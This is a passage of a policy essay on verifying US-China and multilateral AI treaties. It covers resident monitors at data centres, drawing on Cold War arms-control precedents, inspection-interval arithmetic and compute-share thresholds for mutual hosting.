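The last Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired. American officials disagreed about whose decision this had been. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Obama administration blamed a deal it had inherited from the George W. Bush administration. Paula DeSutter, who had run verification at Bush's State Department, replied that there was no such deal, only a proposal she had sent to the Russians in November 2008. The proposal left out Votkinsk because the Bush administration did not plan to limit missiles and so had no need to count them. Obama's negotiators did want to limit missiles, she said, and they were free to ask for the monitors back.

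A source close to the negotiations explained Russia's position in RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), saying that Russia had not monitored comparable American plants since 2001 and that other arms control measures were available. The same article reported that Washington was still insisting on monitoring at Votkinsk, whereas The Washington Times had written three days earlier that the administration had decided not to seek a new agreement to stay. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) partly supports both accounts, reporting that the Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring and that Russia later rebuffed American efforts to restore it.

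The Americans could also give way because they needed the residents less, and the Congressional Research Service gives the main reasons. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten, and it might have had trouble maintaining even the number the new treaty allowed. After 15 years of START inspections, Washington had a good idea of how many mobile missiles Russia had. Both governments also wanted cheaper and simpler verification, and said so in the preamble. In place of the residents, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, which gave the United States time to observe it by satellite. Every missile now had a serial number that inspectors could check at the bases.

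Some Republicans in Congress thought this was a bad trade. One aide told The Washington Times that "you can't count mobile missiles from space." The Union of Concerned Scientists considered the new system as reliable as the old one, and for missiles it was probably right, given how few Russia was making. I am much less confident that the same reasoning applies to AI. Satellite operators who know when to look can see a missile leave a factory, but they can't recognise a lorry full of processors, and chip production is large and not well understood by both sides. Resident monitors had also counted missiles at Votkinsk for two decades before they became unnecessary, whereas AI negotiators would start without any count.

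### Uranium plants and a shared inspectorate

Two nuclear cases cover some of what the missile plants do not. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as material for reactor fuel. The last shipment was in 2013. American monitors had a permanent office at a plant in Novouralsk, in the Urals, where Russia diluted some of the uranium, and they made shorter visits to other Russian plants. Russia had matching rights at American sites that handled the diluted uranium, including the right to an office at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio.

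Washington wanted to know that the fuel came from weapons-grade uranium, and Moscow wanted to know that the Americans weren't turning it back into weapons. Unlike the monitors at Votkinsk, the Americans could go inside the plants. Instruments on the pipes measured the uranium's flow and enrichment, while people checked the equipment and records. Plan A proposes much the same division of work between instruments and people for data centres. Russia had a strong reason to cooperate, because it was earning billions of dollars from the sales. But the agreement covered only the uranium Russia had chosen to sell, so the Americans learned little about how much it had kept. Similarly, monitoring a state's declared data centres would reveal little about how many others it had.

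Argentina and Brazil chose an arrangement without resident monitors. Both had run enrichment programmes outside international inspection, and each had reason to wonder what the other was doing. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine nuclear facilities and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. The two countries' nuclear authorities provide the inspectors, who check the records, measure the material and then leave.

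ABACC's approach falls between MIRI's two draft treaties, one of which would rely on an international agency and the other on the rival governments' own inspectors. An Argentine inspector in Brazil works for a joint agency, but Argentina's government can still trust that one of its own citizens has seen the plant. American and Chinese engineers could work for a joint body on the same terms, and they could be resident monitors. The political conditions would be harder to copy. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil had visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, before the agency existed, and neither country had nuclear weapons to protect. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the same facilities under a separate four-party agreement, so neither country has to rely on ABACC alone.

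## Deciding whether resident monitors are needed

The United States kept resident monitors at Votkinsk while it had to tell a lawful missile from a banned one, and gave them up when advance notices, satellites and visits could handle most of the verification. Drafters of an AI agreement can reason the same way. Residents are hard to negotiate, and they put a rival government's employees in a sensitive building every day, so it makes sense to ask for them only after checking that nothing less intrusive will do. That check starts with the rule the monitors would verify.

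### What someone has to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Suppose two countries agree that nobody may release a powerful model before testing whether it helps people build biological weapons. A verifier would have to confirm that the host trained the declared model as it said it did, and that the model passed the test. The verifier would also have to account for all the computing at known data centres, in case the host trained a second, undeclared model, and confirm that there were no hidden data centres.

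Resident monitors can help with the first three tasks, but they can do little to find hidden data centres. The effort they require would be better spent on chip sales records and intelligence work if the drafter is mostly worried about secret facilities.

At a declared site, resident monitors are most useful against violations that leave little lasting evidence. Visiting inspectors can still discover a missing chip or a broken seal a month later, but a training run may be over in hours, leaving a file that the host can move and logs that the host controls.

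Resident monitors also need something they can check by looking. A rack that is training a forbidden model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions, but a person can see whether a rack is switched off and check which cables connect it to its neighbours. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Scher and colleagues point out that slow cables could therefore limit a data centre to inference. Negotiators can make a rule about computing checkable by residents if they can turn it into a rule about power and cables, much as the INF negotiators turned a question about missile types into a measurement of length.

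### What states can check from outside

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre and don't require the host's consent. For FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a researcher followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and identified the equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The images did not always match the companies' announcements. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can identify data halls, substations, backup generators and cooling towers, and roughly estimate a site's capacity, but can't see the chips indoors. The study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller data centres may be inside existing city buildings.

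A government can also use the amount of electricity reaching a data centre to estimate roughly how many operations its chips perform, though Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They add that a state could hide a data centre by putting it inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a large body of water. Customs records would miss chips that a country made for itself, and shell companies could disguise chip purchases.

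If countries promise only to announce new data centres above 100 megawatts, satellites and power data will probably expose a serious breach, so the agreement doesn't need resident monitors. Rules about what the chips compute are harder to check remotely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from an Oxford research group, concludes that states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing from outside, so methods that don't need the host's cooperation are of limited use.

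### How much a violator could compute between visits

Visits could begin soon after an agreement, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Suppose, for illustration, that a declared data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that its owner may use them to run models but not to train new ones. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a real job might achieve half of that. The whole site then performs

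100,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

which is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and this site could reach that limit in 5.6 hours. (With less precise arithmetic, which many AI jobs tolerate, it would take about half as long.)

Suppose that inspectors come every 90 days and the owner starts an illegal training run at a random time. On average, the next visit is 45 days away, and by then the site has performed about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 200 times MIRI's limit. A random start is an optimistic assumption, because an owner who knows the schedule will start the day after the inspectors leave and have almost twice as long.

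The table gives the same calculation for other schedules and for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Each entry is the average amount of illegal computing before the next visit, as a multiple of MIRI's limit.

| Time between visits | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 194 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 65 | 0.65 |
| 7 days | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 day | 2.2 | 0.02 |

Even daily visits are too infrequent for the large site, and an inspector who visits every day might as well be resident. Monthly visits would be enough for the small site. Quarterly visits would keep the average violation under the limit only at sites with about 500 H100-equivalents or fewer.

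These averages assume that the run is still going when the inspectors arrive, or that it has left evidence. An owner could train a model just over the limit in 5.6 hours. If visits averaged one every 90 days, the chance of a visit during the run would be about one in 400. Challenge inspections, which come at short notice, would not help much either, since MIRI's draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country, across all its sites.

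If the limit were loosened to 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site would need about 230 days to reach it, and quarterly inspectors would come at least twice during the run. The drafter should therefore compare the time between visits with the site's breakout time, which is how long it would need to do what the agreement forbids. Visits can work if several fit within the breakout time, but a site of this size would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP too quickly for that.

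Resident monitors can still miss things, so their presence alone does not solve the problem. The calculation for visits measures only how long the owner has before anyone comes. Suppose a resident team has a one-in-five chance each day of noticing an illegal run. The team will take five days on average to notice it, during which the site performs about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about a ninth of the figure for quarterly visits, but still more than 20 times the limit.

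With a limit this low, the parties need something that stops the run from starting, such as slow cables, switched-off chips or a required signature. Residents would then make sure that nobody changed the cables or switched the chips back on, which is much easier than recognising an illegal computation.

### Whether instruments can do the watching

Instruments could also monitor the cables around the clock, without the host country having to issue visas to foreign monitors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a light arrangement of this kind, in which data centres would be monitored remotely and inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. The inspectors might do no more than check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring.

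Resident monitors are unnecessary if the instruments are good enough. Random checks are very effective when tampering leaves a mark. For example, if the host had tampered with one rack in every hundred, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. At the large site described above, one percent of the chips would need about 23 days to reach MIRI's limit, so even fairly infrequent visits would put a cheating host at risk of being caught.

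The instruments for verifying AI rules are not good enough yet. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely separate ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the hardware until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how well they keep quiet.

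Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that a developer can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules must cover even secret military computing. An agreement that covered only large civilian sites might be easier to check. Still, a government that signed in 2027 would probably have to rely on people for the first few years.

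Better hardware would still need people on site at first. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines instruments that engineers could add to existing AI chips, in principle using off-the-shelf parts, without any confidential data leaving the building. The design requires guards and inspectors to make sure that the devices are wired correctly and stay that way. Resident monitors could do this until seals and tamper-proof enclosures were reliable enough for visiting inspectors to take over.

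The choice probably won't depend on cost. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices for sampling the traffic inside a data centre would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to its cost. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so the devices would cost at least $6 million to $47 million. Paying 30 residents $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year. Both figures are small next to the price of the chips. The host will worry much more about what the residents might learn and send home.

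### The rival's inspectors or neutral ones

Even if a site needs monitors around the clock, they could work for an international agency rather than for another treaty party. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied earlier treaties using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time.

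Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own international inspectorate. Two states can easily inspect each other, but ten states inspecting one another would need 90 teams. Governments would also find it harder to dismiss a neutral agency's findings as political. The proposed inspectorate would rely mainly on a global network that monitored power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, with on-site inspections as a backup. Unusual computing patterns would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, whereas under earlier treaties states have tended not to demand one when the suspect had a powerful ally.

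The proposal for automatic triggers is good and would avoid the veto in MIRI's draft. The statistics are weaker support than they look, because they count what negotiators chose, not which inspectors caught more cheats. The bilateral figure is unsurprising, since two governments seldom set up an agency just for themselves. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. The analysis also came out of a two-day research event.

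The paper also reports, less prominently, that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This may be more useful to a treaty drafter than the paper's more prominent results. The difference makes sense because an agency with hundreds of sites can't put a team in each. A government that chooses neutral inspectors will therefore probably get cameras and visits at most sites, and resident monitors only at a few large ones.

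Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on their own analysis. They also think two separate efforts would give some protection if one missed something. The arrangement would also leave both countries' existing intelligence work unchanged. An agency that could reassure both countries by itself would need its own intelligence capabilities, and Scher and colleagues say creating one with enough capability would be unprecedented.

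MIRI's argument is stronger for a deal between the United States and China. If a large site can pass the limit in six hours, a monitor should be able to call her own capital without waiting for an agency to approve her report. The Uppsala argument gets stronger as more countries join. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to want a permanent team at every mid-sized data centre in Europe and the Gulf, and the governments there may prefer an agency's inspectors to monitors from either country. A treaty can use both arrangements, with resident monitors from the other country at the biggest American and Chinese sites and the agency's inspectors everywhere else.

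### Whether the current talks should aim for this

All of this assumes that the two governments want an agreement that limits AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the new US-China dialogue should not seek one. They want experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side offering restraint in exchange for the other's.

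MacCarthy and Schonander's reasons are practical. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. If the United States used safety talks to press China to restrict its open models, they argue, China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Their example of success is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government wanted that restraint for its own reasons, so neither had to make its commitment conditional on the other's.

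This is sound advice for the dialogue in 2026. The two governments have done roughly what it recommends, and even their modest November understanding on military AI is vague. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An American official who brought up Chinese resident monitors in Texas would probably set the talks back.

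But separate, voluntary restraint works only when each government would have restrained itself anyway. A country that stops training larger models while its rival continues may fall behind and do little to reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues cite this risk as a reason verification could be crucial. Sharing test methods can't solve that problem, even if the experts on both sides get along well.

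MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust. If Harack and colleagues are right that verification technology needs five years, engineers need to start before then. They can work outside the dialogue, without waiting for a negotiation, while officials keep to their shorter agenda. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026 by a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

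### How much trust inspection still requires

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes that Plan A's verification would be "trustless". He argues that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence, the bodies that settle disputes, and each other's declarations of how much computing power they have. Each would also have to believe that the other wasn't using the inspections to spy.

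He is right that a state still needs some trust, but inspection can greatly reduce how much. Washington doesn't have to believe a Chinese inventory if Americans can count the racks and compare the total with sales records. It doesn't have to trust a neutral inspector if it sends its own inspectors. Engineers from both sides can examine the instruments before anyone installs them. The Americans at Votkinsk had scales and an X-ray machine because they did not trust Soviet declarations about what was in a canister.

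This reply doesn't resolve two of Friedman's worries. Counting racks at declared sites doesn't prove that the declaration is complete, so treaty drafters have to use other methods to check that. Resident monitors also make spying easier, and drafters have to limit that risk with rules about access.

Friedman's further argument, which is harder to answer, is that monitoring may show that a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Resident monitors couldn't keep a government in an agreement it had decided to leave. He reports that Plan A gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

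Resident monitors can warn of violations. A member of the AI Futures Project, replying to a different critic, argued that openness about research, backed by each side's ability to disable the other's computers, would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That is plausible as long as they can settle a dispute before the violation is complete. At a large site, this means keeping the chips off while the governments argue.

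Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He also considers managed access to declared civilian clusters worthwhile, where monitors could verify particular facts while the host concealed unrelated secrets. A trial with a few resident monitors at one civilian data centre in each country would fit this approach, and either government could end it by sending the monitors home.

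### When residents are worth their cost

The best candidate for resident monitors is a very large data centre that once trained frontier models and is now allowed only to run them. It could break a low limit long before visiting inspectors returned, and the evidence might be gone by then. If the parties have fitted slow cables or switched off part of the site, residents can check that those restrictions stay in place. Residents are most useful in the first few years, before either government can safely leave monitoring instruments unattended at the other's sites. The case for residents also depends on a serious effort to find undeclared sites.

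Resident monitors are not worth the effort at a cluster of a few hundred H100-equivalents, where quarterly visits would hold the average violation below even MIRI's limit. They also add little if a rule only restricts where chips are, since seals, cameras and occasional counts can check that, or if a limit is so high that a site would need most of a year to reach it. If a host would confine the residents to an office with no view of the racks, cables or records, the sending state would do better to bargain for good instruments and regular visits.

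Resident monitors can be necessary in one country but not the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can automate almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows down, and the resulting agreement puts nearly all of the monitoring in the United States. If China's sites were small enough for visits, resident American monitors there would add little to verification, though the United States might still demand them in return for hosting China's.

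## Setting the threshold at which hosting becomes mutual

An agreement that put resident monitors in only one of two rival countries could be hard to keep. The one-sided monitoring at Votkinsk under START I gave Russia a reason to oppose continuing it in 2009. Drafters who want reciprocal hosting need a rule for when it starts and which countries it binds.

A natural rule would require two countries to host each other's monitors once each had a certain share of the world's AI computing capacity, such as 10 percent. No published proposal seems to use a share threshold of this kind. MIRI's draft names the United States and China as the inspecting countries and sets its limits as fixed quantities. Plan A also starts from those two countries, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it as letting both of them know where all the chips are. Anyone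 who wants a share threshold therefore has to design it themselves. The most detailed model to start from is MIRI's absolute threshold, which is set as a fixed quantity.

### Why MIRI chose 16 chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Verifiers then have to check everything above it. Drafters can state the threshold as a total number of operations, in FLOP, or as a speed, in FLOP per second. MIRI's draft limits training runs by total and unmonitored clusters by speed, at 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster's speed multiplied by its running time gives the largest training run it could have completed.

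Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in FP8, a low-precision number format, and that a real training run achieves half of that. Sixteen H100s then perform

16 × 0.5 × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that speed they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where its ban begins. The owner of an undeclared cluster could train a model that should have had approval, but would have to run the cluster for years to train a forbidden one.

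The draft by Scher and colleagues treats a cluster of chips as over the limit if either its speed or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. They included memory to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small clusters. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job or have fast enough links between machines. An owner therefore can't avoid the limit by putting eight H100s in each of three servers in one building.

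Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so this limit would also keep hobbyists from breaking the rule by accident. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, since small clusters are hard to find. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the commentary on MIRI's earlier draft, gives the same reasons for the same limit, and both versions allow it to be lowered to eight later.

The limit of 16 unmonitored chips is very low compared with the largest AI projects because it follows from MIRI's cap on training, which is 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs in 2025, is 500 times larger than the cap and would take 16 H100s roughly a thousand years. If negotiators raised the cap to 10²⁶ FLOP and still wanted cheating to take two years, they could let people keep 1,600 chips unmonitored.

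An absolute threshold also goes out of date. Astral Codex Ten's article says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 percent a year. If that continues, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s will fall from $500,000 to about $84,000 in five years, and many more people will own that much. If algorithms also keep improving threefold each year, two chips will be about as dangerous after two years as 16 were at the start.

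The 16-chip limit determines which clusters a country must declare and open to monitoring, but not whose monitors should live there. The threshold for hosting has to be much higher, since a cluster of 17 chips wouldn't justify a resident team, and it has to be based on a comparison between countries.

### An invented world with four parties

A party's share is its capacity divided by the total. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which the four countries in a treaty have 17.4 million and countries outside it have the remaining 2.6 million.

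| Country | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Share of the parties' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 million | 60% | 69% |
| B | 3 million | 15% | 17% |
| C | 1.4 million | 7% | 8% |
| D | 1 million | 5% | 6% |

If two countries must host each other once both have 10 percent of the world total, the rule binds A and B. They make one pair and need two missions, where a mission is one country's team of resident monitors in another. Halving the threshold to 5 percent binds all four countries, which make six pairs and need twelve missions, six times as many. In general, n countries need n(n − 1) missions.

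A share threshold at least limits how many countries can qualify for mutual hosting, because no more than ten countries can each have 10 percent of the world's chips. An absolute threshold has no such limit. As chips get cheaper, dozens of countries could pass 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### What to count

Chips are the simplest thing to count, but a country close to the threshold will look for ways to lower its official count. Under MIRI's draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, so a party can't shrink its total by declaring a warehouse full of chips defective.

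The parties also have to agree on how many of one chip count as equal to another. The draft rates chips by their speed in FP16, a more precise format than FP8. This would undervalue a chip designed mainly for low-precision arithmetic, which many AI jobs can use. *How to Catch a GPU* mentions an alternative measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about the same in FP8 as in FP16, because it works twice as fast on numbers half as long. Negotiators may find it hard to agree on a measure if one country's chips do much better under one of them.

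It makes more sense to count every AI chip towards the threshold than to count only training capacity, even though training capacity is closer to what the other side worries about. A count of training capacity would leave out chips that can only run finished models, for instance because slow cables connect them. But owners can replace cables, and a party could cut its share on paper without giving up any chips. It also makes sense to offer lighter monitoring at sites where the cables really are slow.

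A threshold based on chip production would give a very different list of hosts. Because of TSMC, Taiwan would be far above any threshold, while most countries with large data centres would be far below it. China would also object to Taiwan joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could accept monitors at its chip plants on similar terms. Chip production is therefore a sensible basis for monitoring chip plants but a poor one for deciding which countries host resident monitors at data centres.

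### Whose chips they are

Many data centres are in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in several more. Suppose a company from A owns 600,000 of the H100-equivalents in D and rents all of them to customers in C. If the treaty counts chips by territory, D keeps its 5 percent. If it counts by owner, D falls to 2 percent and A rises to 63. If it counts by user, C rises from 7 percent to 10 and might have to host foreign monitors because of chips in D.

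Territory should determine where monitors live, because only the government in charge of a place can give them visas and require companies to admit them. MIRI's draft accordingly makes each party responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction. But basing the trigger on territory would reward countries for building abroad. C could stay below 10 percent indefinitely by putting each new data centre in a friendly country outside the treaty. In an article on countries that refuse to join, MIRI lists secret collaboration of this kind among the ways those countries could undermine an agreement.

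Drafters could deal with this by counting such a site twice, once for the country where it stands and once for the country whose companies own or rent most of it. The shares would then add up to more than 100 percent, and more than ten countries could in principle reach a 10 percent threshold, but that seems a minor drawback. Monitors would still live only where the government had agreed to host them, so double-counting a site outside the treaty would raise C's obligations at home without giving monitors access to that site.

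Alliances raise a similar question. If C and D joined the treaty as a single union, the union would have 12 percent and would have to host, but neither would have to if they joined separately. The European Union is the obvious real example, and negotiators should settle whether it joins as one party or as separate states before anyone knows which choice would avoid the hosting requirement.

### The world's total or the parties' total

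Dividing a party's chips by the parties' total uses only declared figures, so nobody has to guess what other countries own, but it makes each party's obligations depend on who else has joined. Suppose A stays out at first. B, C and D have 5.4 million H100-equivalents between them, and their shares are 56, 26 and 19 percent. With a 10 percent threshold, all three host each other's monitors. When A joins, C's share drops to 8 percent and D's to 6, so both can send the monitors home, although neither has given up any chips.

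The world total doesn't have this problem, and errors in it matter less than one might expect. If countries outside the treaty had twice as many chips as the parties thought, B's share would fall only from 15 percent to 13. D would fall below 5 percent, but a country exactly at the threshold is always sensitive to small errors.

The parties could also fix the total in advance, as the Paris Agreement on climate change did in 2015. Under Article 21, it would enter into force after at least 55 parties had joined that together accounted for at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. The negotiators calculated these shares from the latest figures that governments had submitted by the day the text was adopted. China's figure was for 2005 and badly out of date, but every government could get the same answer from the same figures. The United States and China joined in September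 2016 with about 38 percent between them, and the agreement took effect two months later.

The 55 percent rule brought a treaty into force but didn't trigger any monitoring, so it is a better model for an AI treaty's entry-into-force clause than for its hosting rule. Even in that clause, a percentage alone could let the treaty take effect without B. In the invented world, A alone passes 55 percent, and A, C and D, which together have 72 percent, could meet a 70 percent rule. If the purpose is for A and B to monitor each other, the clause should require both of them by name.

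### Real shares, and who should measure them

Real countries' shares are much less certain than the ones in the table. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters on American soil as of May 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report, cites the research group Epoch AI and puts the share that the United States controls at about 75 percent, which isn't necessarily the same as the share on its soil. In Epoch's data for spring 2025, China had about 15 percent.

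Epoch estimated that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, China's true share was higher than the database shows. The figures are also a year and a half old, and the Carnegie paper forecast that the industry would spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. America's biggest technology companies accounted for about $670 billion of that forecast, though presumably not all of it would be spent in America.

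Smuggling makes China's total even harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. In a world of 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference between those two numbers is 4.5 percent of the total. On present evidence, a 10 percent threshold would bind the United States and China and probably nobody else, but China's margin above it would be about as large as the uncertainty from smuggling alone.

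Each party would first have to count its own chips. MIRI's draft requires a register of every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. Parties update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The other parties can compare the register with sales records and satellite images. Baker and colleagues suggest also asking data-centre suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. If a country declared 1 million chips but had bought cooling equipment for 2 million, it would have to explain the difference.

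A share rule gives countries an unusual incentive to cheat, because a party near the threshold can lower its share by exaggerating everyone else's chips as well as by hiding its own. Its rivals have an incentive to overstate its share. Suppose C declares 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but A's intelligence services believe it may have 2.2 million, which would put C just above 10 percent. The treaty could put the burden of proof on C, as the INF Treaty did on the host. C would then have to accept resident monitors unless it let visiting inspectors count its chips. C needs that alternative because A could inflate its estimate to get its monitors in.

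The parties should collect figures every quarter but decide who hosts only once a year. Setting up a mission takes time, as it did at Votkinsk. But if the annual decision counted only chips already in use, a fast-growing country could be far past the threshold before the first monitor arrived. The count should therefore include the planned capacity of large data centres under construction, which satellites can usually see.

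Countries will also hover around the threshold. With a single threshold of 10 percent, C would have to admit monitors, send them home and invite them back if its share of the world total were 10.1 percent one year, then 9.8, then 10.2. To avoid this, a country might start hosting at 10 percent and stop only after two annual counts below 7 percent. The INF Treaty's 12-month rule created a similar delay.

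The gap between the two thresholds needs to be wider than the error in the measurements. China's chip total is so uncertain that a gap of three percentage points would probably be too narrow. The parties should also close both missions in a pair together or keep both open. Otherwise, if B fell below 7 percent, it could send A's monitors home while keeping its own in A, and the treaty would reproduce the imbalance that START I created by accident.

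### Which pairs must host each other

Hosting might become mutual when either country in a pair reaches the threshold, or only when both do. Drafters could also skip the calculation and name the two countries in the treaty. The table gives the result of each choice in the invented world.

| Threshold | Either country reaches it | Both countries reach it | A and B named in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
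| 20% | 3 pairs, 6 missions | none | 1 pair, 2 missions |
| 10% | 5 pairs, 10 missions | 1 pair, 2 missions | 1 pair, 2 missions |
| 5% | 6 pairs, 12 missions | 6 pairs, 12 missions | 1 pair, 2 missions |

Requiring both countries to reach the threshold keeps the number of missions low, but it can exempt the most powerful country from hosting. With a 20 percent threshold, A hosts nobody despite having three-fifths of the world's chips, because no other country reaches the threshold. Even with a lower threshold that B met, A could become exempt if B's share later fell below it. Such a treaty would not protect anyone against a runaway leader, which is the danger China faces in the scenario where the United States has 80 percent of the chips.

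Under the "either" rule, A would have to host monitors from B, C and D even with a threshold of 20 percent, and each of them would host monitors from A. This is fairer to countries that worry about the leader, but it also creates missions that hardly anyone wants. At 10 percent, B and D would have to exchange monitors even if they are close allies. A small party would have to find engineers willing to live abroad for months, while A would have to accommodate three foreign teams at its largest data centres. Allowing a pair to waive its missions by mutual consent would eliminate some of the unwanted ones, and C and D could share one team in A.

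Naming the United States and China avoids arguments about conversion rates, owners and smuggled chips. But names can go out of date, which is why the INF Treaty backed its two named plants with a general rule. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so its categories have never suited India, which tested one in 1974. If a third country built as many chips as China, a treaty naming only the original two would need an amendment. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council add members, but only if its existing members all agree.

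For a treaty signed in the next few years, naming the United States and China looks like the better choice. The best available figures suggest that a 10 percent threshold would select the same two countries, and if the treaty names them, neither could leave the arrangement by disputing a statistic. The treaty could then apply the threshold to all other countries, so that a third country that reached it would exchange monitors with both. The parties could put off solving the measurement problems until a third country might be close to the threshold.

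### A small share can be a large cluster

Suppose that a fifth country, E, joins the treaty with 1 percent of the world's capacity. E is far below every threshold in the table. But 1 percent of 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents, and if each runs at half of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together they perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, would take them

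10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. They would reach the limit itself in less than three hours.

Scher and colleagues' point that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips applies equally to countries. Share thresholds are flawed because a country can fall below one without giving up any chips. Suppose A doubles the world total by adding 20 million H100-equivalents, and B builds nothing. B's share falls from 15 percent to 7.5, below the 10 percent threshold, but B still has all 3 million of its chips, and better algorithms have probably made them more dangerous.

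A share threshold suits a government that mainly fears losing a race. Such a government will watch A much more closely than E, because A could complete E's 12-day training run in under five hours if it used all its chips. A government that fears a catastrophe from any sufficiently powerful model has to worry about both parties, so an absolute threshold suits it better.

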